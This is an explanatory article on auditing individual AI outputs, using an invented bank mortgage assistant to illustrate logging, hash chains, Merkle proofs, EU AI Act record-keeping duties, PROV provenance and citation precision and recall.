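# Auditing AI outputs through the process that produced them

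## What auditing an AI answer involves

An audit is a systematic, independent examination of something against a standard, based on evidence. Accountants have long audited company books, but audits of AI systems are much newer, and many of them examine a system's behaviour across many cases. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a program American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS and found a pattern of racial bias in its scores across many people.

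Auditing a single answer is a different job. Something has gone wrong with one output, and an outsider wants to know how it came about. The outsider has to examine the *generating process*, meaning everything that led to the output: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, the documents and tools it used, the settings of the run and any human approvals. Unless somebody built the system to preserve this evidence, much of it will be gone by the time anyone asks.

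### A mortgage recommendation

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented but ordinary case. A retail bank launches BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions, estimates what they can afford and routes them to staff. Human loan officers keep the formal authority to lend. The assistant runs on a language model from an outside provider. After a risk committee approved the model and the training data, the bank fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on its own customer service transcripts and mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, choose the generation settings, connect the assistant to the catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and release it to some of the bank's customers.

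Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed the assistant's guidance, and the bank's underwriters then said the recommended mortgage was unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

The bank's investigators need to know which fine-tuned version was serving that customer at the time, which template and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone made an emergency fix and who authorised it. In many current deployments, according to Ojewale and colleagues, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. Their list mostly covers versions and approvals, but an investigator would also want the exchange itself, including the income figure the customer typed, and the catalogue entries as they stood that day. Without these, nobody can tell a bad recommendation from a sensible one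 based on bad information.

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a reviewer can use the records alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. They surveyed research on AI trading agents and found no study that records everything the test requires. American bank supervisors offer little help, since the model-risk guidance they issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI.

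### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The bank's software first combines the template's instructions, the customer's message and whatever it has retrieved from the catalogue into one text. The model then computes a score for every token that could come next in this text. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs.

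Picking the token involves chance, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

Suppose the assistant has written "I would suggest a" and only three tokens can come next: "fixed" with a score of 2, "tracker" with 1 and "variable" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The software gives each token a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then draws a random number and picks the token whose share contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.70 falls just past the share of "fixed" and into that of "tracker", so the customer reads about a tracker mortgage. At temperature 0.5, the same draw yields "fixed".

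The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed gives the same draws. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token. Neither setting is enough to let an investigator repeat the run months later. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that these settings reduce variation within one version of a model but do not keep that version in service.

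An *agent* is a language model that can act by writing requests to use tools, such as an affordability calculator. The software running the model carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. BankGPT does a little of this when it looks up rates.

Each stage leaves something that the bank could keep:

| Stage | What the bank could record | What an investigator would learn |
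|---|---|---|
| Assembling the input | Template version, customer's message, time | What the customer disclosed, and under which instructions the assistant ran |
| Retrieval | Query, documents returned, their versions | Whether the rates and eligibility rules were current |
| Scoring | Identity of the weights and of the software | Which fine-tuned version was live |
| Sampling | Temperature, seed, tokens chosen | How far chance entered into the recommendation |
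| Tool calls | Arguments, results, failed attempts | Which figures went into the affordability estimate |
| Human decisions | Approvals, overrides, emergency fixes | Who allowed this configuration to reach customers |

The table omits the arithmetic between the input and the scores. Anyone with the weights and the exact input can recompute it, but it consists of billions of operations, and nobody can find the reason for an answer just by reading them.

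The detail in each log entry matters as much as whether the entry exists. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper also proves that if the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the record whether the system complied, however many events it contains. For example, a bank may have a rule that its assistant can recommend a product only after the customer has stated an income. If the log has no income field, the verdict on every recommendation is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

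### Traceability, auditability and their neighbours

*Traceability* is the ability to link an output back to the data, versions, settings, decisions and people that led to it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes traceability for an agent as the ability to reconstruct the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls behind an action. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for a broader account that covers how the system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Under that broader account, the mortgage investigation extends to the committee that approved the training transcripts.

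An AI system is *auditable* if an independent party can obtain enough evidence to judge how it produced an output. For Nian and colleagues, accountability is the goal, auditability is the property of the system that makes the goal reachable, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened and assigning responsibility.

These words are close in meaning to several others, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to look for cases where one property holds and the next does not.

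If a bank links every AI answer to the version, template and approvals behind it, but keeps those links in a private database that its own engineers can edit and outsiders cannot see, the answers are traceable but not auditable.

Auditability does not require *transparency*, which means making information about a system available to the people who deal with it. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9*, which covers tools that score the risk posed by criminal defendants, calls for unalterable audit trails that let auditors recompute an individual's score. It argues that people can then trust the tool's integrity even if parts of it are undisclosed.

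A developer might publish a model's weights, code and training data for anyone to download. That is about as transparent as a system gets, and still nobody could say how those billions of numbers yield "tracker" rather than "fixed". What is missing is *explainability*, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. *Interpretability*, on the same account, concerns what the output means given the system's purpose. A simple scoring formula that adds up weighted income, debts and deposit has a mechanism anyone can display, yet a customer who receives the result "0.62" may have no idea what it means for choosing a mortgage. (Usage varies. Verma and colleagues define explainability as making a system's processes understandable to people, which takes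 in some of what NIST counts as interpretability.)

*Accountability* needs people and institutions. Ojewale and colleagues say it requires identifiable actors, a way to question them, and the possibility of consequences. Even if the assistant told the customer plainly why it recommended the product and what the recommendation meant, there might be no one at the bank who has to answer for it.

A complete trace also does not show whether each step was warranted. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) uses *justifiability* only to mean whether the evidence available at the time supported putting a system into use. For example, an investigator may trace BankGPT's release to a signed approval, then find that the approval relied on tests of an earlier version.

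### Four questions

People who talk about "verifying" an AI answer can mean any of four things:

1. Is the record intact?
2. Was the declared model run?
3. Do the visible steps account for the answer?
4. Is the answer right?

A yes to one of them settles none of the others.

The record is intact if nobody has altered or removed entries since the system wrote them. Engineers can make a log *tamper-evident*, so that later changes can be detected, but few have done so for agents. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed offered this protection. Even perfect protection covers only changes made after an entry is written, so if the software recorded the wrong template number, the log will still contain the wrong number.

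The model's identity is a weak point because the bank has to take its supplier's word for it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one described in the company's safety documents. A model's name doesn't reliably identify it either. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. A supplier can also change filters, hidden instructions or the routing of requests without changing the model's weights. A fingerprint computed from a component itself is more reliable than a name because it changes whenever the component does. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems and found none whose default records include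 such a fingerprint for the model version, instructions, tools and settings together.

Suppose the record is intact and the model is the declared one. The assistant wrote that the customer's income "comfortably covers" the repayments, and then recommended the product. That reasoning may have produced the recommendation, or the assistant may have recommended the product because the template listed it first. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. A log alone can't establish it because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail shows the order of events and not their causes. Ren and colleagues put an agent's own account at the bottom of their ranking of evidence, on a par with what a company's managers tell the auditor, and put records from outside parties such as brokers and exchanges at the top.

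Lastly, an answer can be wrong even when every step is genuine. Ren and colleagues follow a fictional trading agent that receives an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys its shares. The headline did lead to the purchase, but it was false. Before the investigation opened in the mortgage case, the underwriters had answered the fourth question by comparing the product with the customer's finances, without knowing how the assistant worked. The investigators still have to answer the other three.

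### How traceable is the assistant?

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, offers a five-level scale of traceability. Xexéo designed it for authors who disclose their use of AI in writing, but it carries over to a bank's assistant without much strain:

- T0: no record of the process exists.
- T1: someone kept partial, informal notes.
- T2: prompts or excerpts are available.
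- T3: full logs are available, with the model's identity, settings and intermediate versions.
- T4: outsiders can verify the provenance independently, for example through signed metadata, authenticated logs or a trusted third party.

The boundaries between traceability levels are imprecise. Xexéo wrote the article with an AI system and rates its traceability as T2 in one passage and T3 in another, based on the same saved conversation.

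BankGPT's facts are spread over trackers and email threads, which puts it at T1, or at T2 if the bank kept the customer's chat. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would record versions, settings and approvals in one dated sequence, which is most of what T3 requires. It would not automatically include the conversation, because their sample software protects privacy by storing fingerprints of each request and response and, at most, a short preview. From that log alone, an investigator could check a copy of the chat that the customer had saved, but could not read the chat itself. If only the bank held the logs, even full ones would leave BankGPT at T3, because T4 requires evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the bank.

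The scale measures how well a reviewer can reconstruct the process, so it helps answer the first two of the four questions but barely helps with the other two. Xexéo explicitly says that a traceable process can still produce poor text.

People disagree about how much any of this should count towards believing an answer. Some would base trust on the model's record. If the assistant's recommendations have proved suitable in nearly all comparable cases, that is a reason to accept the next one, even if nobody can follow how it was produced. This position is related to *reliabilism*, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Others would base trust on the visible process behind each answer, so that the customer with the unsuitable mortgage can demand the steps that led to that recommendation, however good the assistant's average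 is.

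## Logs and audit trails

An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that others can review it. People who trust an AI assistant because of its track record need an audit trail to know which version produced that record, and those who would rather inspect the process behind an answer need one to see what happened and in what order.

### What to record

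*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record each time an agent acts: the material the model drew on, the action it proposed, the rules the software checked that action against, any approvals, the command that ran, what changed as a result, the code versions, and the identity of any other agent that asked for the action. The list separates the proposal from the command because the two can differ. If BankGPT requests an affordability calculation using a monthly income of 2,600 and a bug passes 26,000 to the calculator, a log of the request alone would make the calculator look broken. The list excludes the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between suppliers and some suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

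These entries describe one action, but an investigator also needs the history of the system that took it. Ojewale and colleagues organize that history by the stages of a model's life. The right-hand column below applies their stages to the unsuitable mortgage.

| Stage | What the trail records | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model choice | Base model and version, how the bank obtained it, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, project owner | Did the bank choose this model to recommend products, or only to explain them? |
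| Adaptation | Versions of the training data and who permitted their use; versions of prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules | Did the training transcripts reflect old lending rules? |
| Evaluation | Results, what the tests covered, known limitations, the release decision and its conditions | Did anyone test the assistant on customers with low incomes? |
| Deployment | Which version went live, when, where and for whom; active settings; who could change it or roll it back | Was this customer in the approved pilot group? |
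| Monitoring | Repeated checks, incidents and how staff handled them, the reason and approval for each update | Had anyone reported similar advice before? |

A supplier that trains its own base model would start its audit trail earlier, with the sources and licences of its training data.

Engineering tools already record much of the technical history, but they tend to omit who agreed to it, so Ojewale and colleagues record human decisions as separate entries. An *approval* authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A *waiver* permits a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a signed-off statement, for example that the bank holds a licence for its data. Each entry names the person who decided, the reason, the model or deployment it covers and any limits. Suppose a manager at the bank waived the low-income tests for a four-week pilot, and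 the customer got the bad recommendation in week six. The investigator could see from the entry that the waiver had expired.

### From the event to the auditor

Ojewale and colleagues divide the system into three layers. The first is a set of *emitters*, small pieces of code that attach to tools the engineers already use. One in the training software logs when fine-tuning starts or ends, along with the versions of the code and data. Another in the release software logs each change to a template or setting, and a third in the web server logs each request. Managers enter their approvals and waivers through a short form.

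Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The shared identifiers let a reviewer connect a training run in March to a release in May. An industry can add its own requirements, such as an approval before every deployment.

The entries go into an *append-only store*, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. The store can be a database with write-once settings, an ordinary file with extra protection, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several companies.

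The auditor uses an interface that checks whether the log is intact, filters it and exports extracts. In the mortgage case, the investigator would search for all entries under the assistant's deployment identifier around the date of the conversation, and would get the tests, releases, template changes and approvals in chronological order. The interface can log these searches too, so that someone can later check who looked at what.

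Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of their audit trail to show that the design fits into common software with few changes. They haven't yet studied how auditors use such a trail.

### Hash chains

In an append-only log, the software blocks changes to existing entries, but an administrator can often bypass it by editing the underlying file. A tamper-evident log can't prevent such edits, but it makes them detectable.

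The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns any text or file into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a change of one letter gives a completely different one. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)*

Here *eᵢ* is the entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash and ‖ means "joined to". The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses an agreed fixed value instead.

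A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the number in the entry, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 0.

| Entry | Content | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template 214 is active | 0 + 214 = 214 | 20 |
| 2 | Customer states a monthly income of 2,600 | 200 + 2,600 = 2,800 | 84 |
| 3 | Assistant recommends product 507 | 840 + 507 = 1,347 | 86 |

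After the complaint, an employee changes the income in entry 2 to 3,600 so that the recommendation looks reasonable. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 200 + 3,600 = 3,800, which leaves a remainder of 17, but the logged value is 84. If the employee has also replaced the 84 with 17, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 170 + 507 = 677, which leaves a remainder of 95, but the logged value is 86.

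The employee can also replace the 86 with 95. The chain is now 20, 17, 95, and every link is correct. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this, and a computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in about a minute. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, since entries 1 and 2 alone make a valid chain.

The remedy is to store the latest hash somewhere the bank cannot change it. If the bank sent 86 to its regulator on the evening of the conversation, both the rebuilt chain and the shortened chain fail as soon as somebody compares their last hashes with the regulator's copy. The hash reveals nothing useful about the conversation, so the regulator doesn't have to receive any customer data.

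The employee can still get around the toy function, because an income of 2,697 also gives 84. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that give the same result.

The outside copy has to be outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own domain still requires outsiders to trust the operator. If the bank publishes a hash every midnight, the employee has until midnight to rewrite that afternoon's entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that publishing more often shortens this window but doesn't eliminate it, and that nothing protects entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

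They also compare places to publish. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. A bank and its customers already have a regulator, so depositing a hash with the regulator would probably be enough.

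### One entry among a million

If the log is a hash chain and the customer holds only the last published hash, the customer would have to recompute every link from the conversation to the end to verify that the conversation is in the log. This would require reading the conversations of everyone who came later.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. For four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the *root*, which the bank publishes.

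To prove that C is in the log, the bank gives the customer C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The customer hashes C, combines that hash with D's hash to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the published root. The customer does not see A, B or D.

Two hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of four, three are enough for a log of eight, and each further doubling adds one hash. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries, and with SHA-256 they take up 640 bytes. The proof covers only that one entry, so it doesn't rule out a contradictory entry elsewhere in the log.

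Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. Their software puts each batch of events into a Merkle tree with root *Mₜ*, then links the batches:

*Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)*

Only *Rₜ* goes onto a public blockchain. If an entire batch disappears, the next published value no longer matches the remaining log. With 100 events per batch, publishing these values cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum.

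### The AuditWeave test

These methods are old, so the practical questions are whether they slow an AI system down and whether the software provides their mathematical guarantees. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured both for a small Python library of the same name.

The AuditWeave library records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each event points back to the events it depended on. For example, a reviewer can trace a recommendation of product 507 back to the model's output, the search that supplied its context, and the version of the rate catalogue that the search found. The library can store a document's hash instead of its text. All events are linked in one SHA-256 chain.

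Recording an event in the log took 22.42 microseconds on average across 10,000 events, about 93 times as long as adding the same data to an ordinary list (0.24 microseconds). If one mortgage answer produced ten events, logging them would add about a quarter of a millisecond, while a single model run or document search typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Nakrani then increased the length of the log from 100 to 100,000 events. Checking the longest chain took 1.21 seconds, and retrieving the full ancestry of its last event took at most 0.11 seconds. Nakrani describes the recording time per event as effectively constant, although it rose from about 27 microseconds in the shortest log to 39 in the longest. Both times are short enough for a bank.

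To test tamper detection, Nakrani built fresh logs and damaged each one by editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event or inserting a forged one. The checker caught the tampering in all 2,000 random trials, 500 of each kind. It even caught forged events that linked correctly to their predecessors, because the next genuine event did not match the forged one.

As Nakrani acknowledges, the perfect score follows from the way a hash chain works, so the trials tested the code more than the idea. None of them included the employee who rebuilds the whole chain. AuditWeave doesn't defend against that on its own, and Nakrani leaves outside publication for future work. Bindschaedler and colleagues included it in their system. On artificial workloads, the system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms.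 This stronger protection also added little overhead, with a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

### What an intact log can miss

A log entry can be wrong when it is written. For example, an emergency fix might switch BankGPT to template 215 while the logging code still reads "214" from an old configuration file. Nakrani assumes that entries are recorded honestly.

The best way to check a log is to compare it with records that other parties keep separately. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each recipient and attachment before an email with an attachment leaves the firm. The agent, a permissions server and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, all three logs match, including the attachment's hash. For another, sent to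 a press address, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the permissions server has no matching approval. An auditor who read only the agent's log would probably have passed that email.

BankGPT's investigators could do something similar with the rate catalogue's query log and the mobile app's record of what it displayed. Separate records can still share a false input, such as an income the customer mistyped, but the investigators would at least know what information the assistant had.

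An omission is harder to catch because an event that nobody logged leaves no broken link. If an engineer bypassed the release software and edited the live template by hand, the log would have no record of the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, and their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unlogged event leaves no gap in the sequence.

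Zhao and colleagues also look for a second record, at a point that every action must pass. In their example, every external email goes through the gateway, so an auditor can match its deliveries against the agent's log in both directions. They prove, within a formal model of such audits, that nobody can confirm a claim about "every" action without evidence of this kind. One verified exception is enough to disprove the claim. When the firm loses an hour of the permissions log in a storage migration, an email from that hour is undecidable if its log entry names no approval.

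The bank could apply the idea to templates by computing the hash of the live template every few minutes and comparing it with the last hash in the log. An action that avoids every recorded route would still go undetected. The problem is worse when several agents share a task because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes, no single log then holds the complete decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial remedy in which each delegated action carries the hash of the request from the other agent's log.

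Even an accurate and complete log doesn't show whether the assistant recommended product 507 because of the customer's income or because the template listed it first.

Nakrani answers that an evidence layer only documents a process, and others judge it. That is fair, but the log can also help investigators test the model. If it records the exact input, version and settings, an investigator can move product 507 down the list, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. This experiment has its own difficulties, but it would be impossible without the log.

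People can be asked to record their reasons when they make a decision, but this captures only the stated reason. According to Zhao and colleagues, no record can show what an approver understood. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which ordinary system logs don't capture. For example, the log may show that a loan officer opened the BankGPT conversation at 10:02 and closed it at 10:03, but not whether the officer could see the customer's income or had the authority to withdraw the recommendation. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging rule and still be useless as evidence that anyone exercised oversight. Better records of roles would help with this, but no amount of logging will explain the model's own choice.

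### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. BankGPT is a borderline case. An assistant that only explains mortgages may well fall outside the list, while one that assesses individual customers' finances comes closer to it. If BankGPT falls outside, the duties below don't apply to it.

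According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The rule defines these events by their purpose. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may become dangerous or be substantially modified, monitor it after its release, and monitor it in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The rule lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

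For everything else, somebody has to decide which fields to log to serve Article 12's purposes. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging every model run, recording training experiments and versioning data. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or approvals, and it doesn't require tamper evidence. A draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues cite says audit records must be tamper-evident, but a draft creates no legal duty.

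The Act divides responsibility between two roles. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. (In this legal sense, a provider need not be the company that runs the model.) The record-keeping duties are similar:

| | Provider (Article 19) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Which logs | Automatic logs under its control | Automatic logs under its control |
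| Minimum period | Six months, unless other law says otherwise | Six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| Longer if | The system's purpose calls for it | The system's purpose calls for it |
| Banks | Keep logs with their financial-law records | Keep logs with their financial-law records |

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises the provider's duties and adds that national authorities can demand access to the logs under Article 21. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists deployers' duties to monitor the system and report serious incidents. A bank meets the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

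None of these requirements applies yet. The original deadline for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved that deadline to 2 December 2027 and set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

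If a bank puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply to it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore launch an assistant in November 2027 and run it for years without these logging duties, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

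### Who holds the evidence

The bank that offers BankGPT adapted the model and put its own name on the assistant, so if the system counted as high-risk, the bank would probably be both provider and deployer. It would have most of the duties, but the company that supplied the base model would hold some of the evidence.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes a common pattern. A decision comes out of a chain of models, data sources, software and business rules, and different companies control different links. Businesses that connect to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents, the settings or any later processing. Meanwhile, the supplier updates the model. The organisation that has to answer for a decision may find that it never had the evidence it needs.

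Because of the words "under its control" in the table, the bank doesn't have to keep its supplier's logs, even if someone needs to see them. The same division between deployer and supplier affects a customer's legal right to an explanation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that this right binds the deployer and not the company that built the system.

The 2026 amendments partly address this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amended text names AI models explicitly, and breaches can lead to fines, but the parties must still work out the details. A bank that wants to know the exact model version behind each answer would be wise to put that in the contract. The Act gives the bank no ready-made method for checking what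 the supplier then reports. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that the law points towards proof of the model version without defining it.

Suppliers have reasons to keep their full logs private, including trade secrets and other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish a signed pointer to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and its hash. The bank would store the pointer in its trail. If a dispute arose, an auditor could check that the supplier's entry matched the pointer without the supplier opening its log to the bank. This works only if the supplier created the pointer when the event happened, which is another reason for the bank and the supplier to agree on the arrangement in advance.

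### How long to keep it

Six months is a short time to keep logs of conversations about a mortgage. The customer's complaint came months after the conversation, and another customer might not discover a problem until a fixed rate ends years later. An investigator would want the bank to keep everything.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits log retention by allowing an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) ties log retention and deletion to these principles. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, so a bank can't use the Act to justify keeping every chat indefinitely.

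Privacy and auditing conflict most over the fields that are most useful to auditors. If a bank removes a customer's income from the log to protect privacy, nobody can check whether the AI's recommendation suited that income. Ojewale and colleagues favour logging metadata over raw text and tightly controlling access, partly because logs of an AI system can easily be used to monitor the staff who use it.

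Deletion also seems to conflict with the hash chain, since removing an entry breaks the links after it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing a hash of each conversation in the chain and the conversation itself in separate, encrypted storage. The bank can then delete the text and the chain will still verify. A hash alone can sometimes reveal the text, though. If an entry contained only a monthly income below 20,000, anyone with the hash could hash every whole number up to 20,000 and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long random value to the entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the bank keeps that value secret and deletes it along with the text.

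Encryption can also limit an auditor to the events under investigation. In one design, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But each batch of events also has a master key, and anyone who holds it can derive the keys to every event in the batch. If a court orders a bank using this design to hand over a master key, every conversation in that batch becomes readable.

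## Tracing an answer to its sources

BankGPT's log can show which catalogue entries the assistant retrieved before it answered. A customer often wants to know where just one sentence came from. The *provenance* of a piece of content, or of a claim within it, is its recorded origin and history.

### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which readers can use to judge its quality or reliability. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the terms. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document, dataset or one version of a web page. An *activity*, such as writing or translating, happens over time, uses existing entities and generates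 new ones. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

Suppose the customer earned 2,600 a month. BankGPT wrote, "Product 507 is open to anyone who earns at least 2,300 a month," and linked the sentence to the bank's product catalogue. In PROV, the history of that sentence is a graph whose arrows point from later things to earlier ones:

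| From | Arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | was generated by | The run that produced the answer |
| The run | used | Version 12 of the catalogue entry, the customer's message, template 214 |
| The run | was associated with | BankGPT, acting on behalf of the bank |
| Version 12 of the entry | was generated by | The catalogue update in March |
| The March update | used | The bank's lending policy |
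| The March update | was associated with | A product manager, acting on behalf of the bank |
| The sentence | was derived from | Version 12 of the entry |

An investigator follows the arrows back from the sentence to the lending policy. If the policy gives the minimum income as 3,200, the product manager swapped two digits and the assistant repeated the mistake. In a similar case from Gil and Miles, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart follows the records back to a government dataset and learns who compiled the chart and for which company.

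The version number matters because a page can change after somebody quotes it. PROV therefore treats a page and each of its versions as separate entities. If BankGPT linked to the live catalogue page, a customer who clicked the link in June might find 3,200 and conclude that the assistant had made up the lower figure.

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes keeping these records along whole chains of systems, even across organisations, and following them forwards as well as back. By tracing forwards from version 12, the bank would find every other customer whose answer used the wrong figure. The records can also clear someone of blame. The model's supplier, for example, could use them to show that the model received 2,300 and passed it on correctly. The paper also suggests acting on provenance while a system is running, so the bank might stop BankGPT from quoting an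 entry that no second employee had checked.

PROV is deliberately general. Xexéo observes that it has no categories for distinguishing a corrected spelling from newly generated text. A bank would therefore have to define its own.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in honestly. The retrieval software can log that the run used version 12 because the software put that entry into the model's input. "Derived from" makes the stronger claim that the sentence's content is at least partly due to the entry, which nobody at the bank observed. PROV still lets the bank assert it. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the format, a PROV record is someone's account of what happened, and two people can file conflicting accounts that are both valid.

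### Counting good citations

Readers seldom see the graph. They see citations, which are links or markers that connect a sentence to a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that researchers still use. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement:

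*precision = (F + P) / N*

Here *N* is the number of citations and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

Suppose BankGPT gives a four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "Product 507 has a fixed rate of 4.6% for five years." | Catalogue entry (gives only the five years), rate sheet (gives only the 4.6%) | Yes, by the two together |
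| "It is open to anyone who earns at least 2,300 a month." | Catalogue entry (full support), page of branch opening hours (no support) | Yes |
| "You can repay early without a fee." | None | No |
| "Most customers in your position choose it." | Advertisement (calls the product popular) | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count (both in the first row and the catalogue entry in the second), so precision is 60%. The two measures detect opposite faults. An assistant that cited every page on the bank's website for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

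The second sentence passes even though its figure is wrong, because the measures compare an answer with its sources and don't check whether the sources are correct.

In early 2023, human raters found average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% across four search engines that write answers. Those products are long out of date, but newer systems have the same problem. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a test in which "deep research" systems, where several agents search the web and compile a long report, had citation accuracy of between 40% and 80%. The paper also describes a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts.

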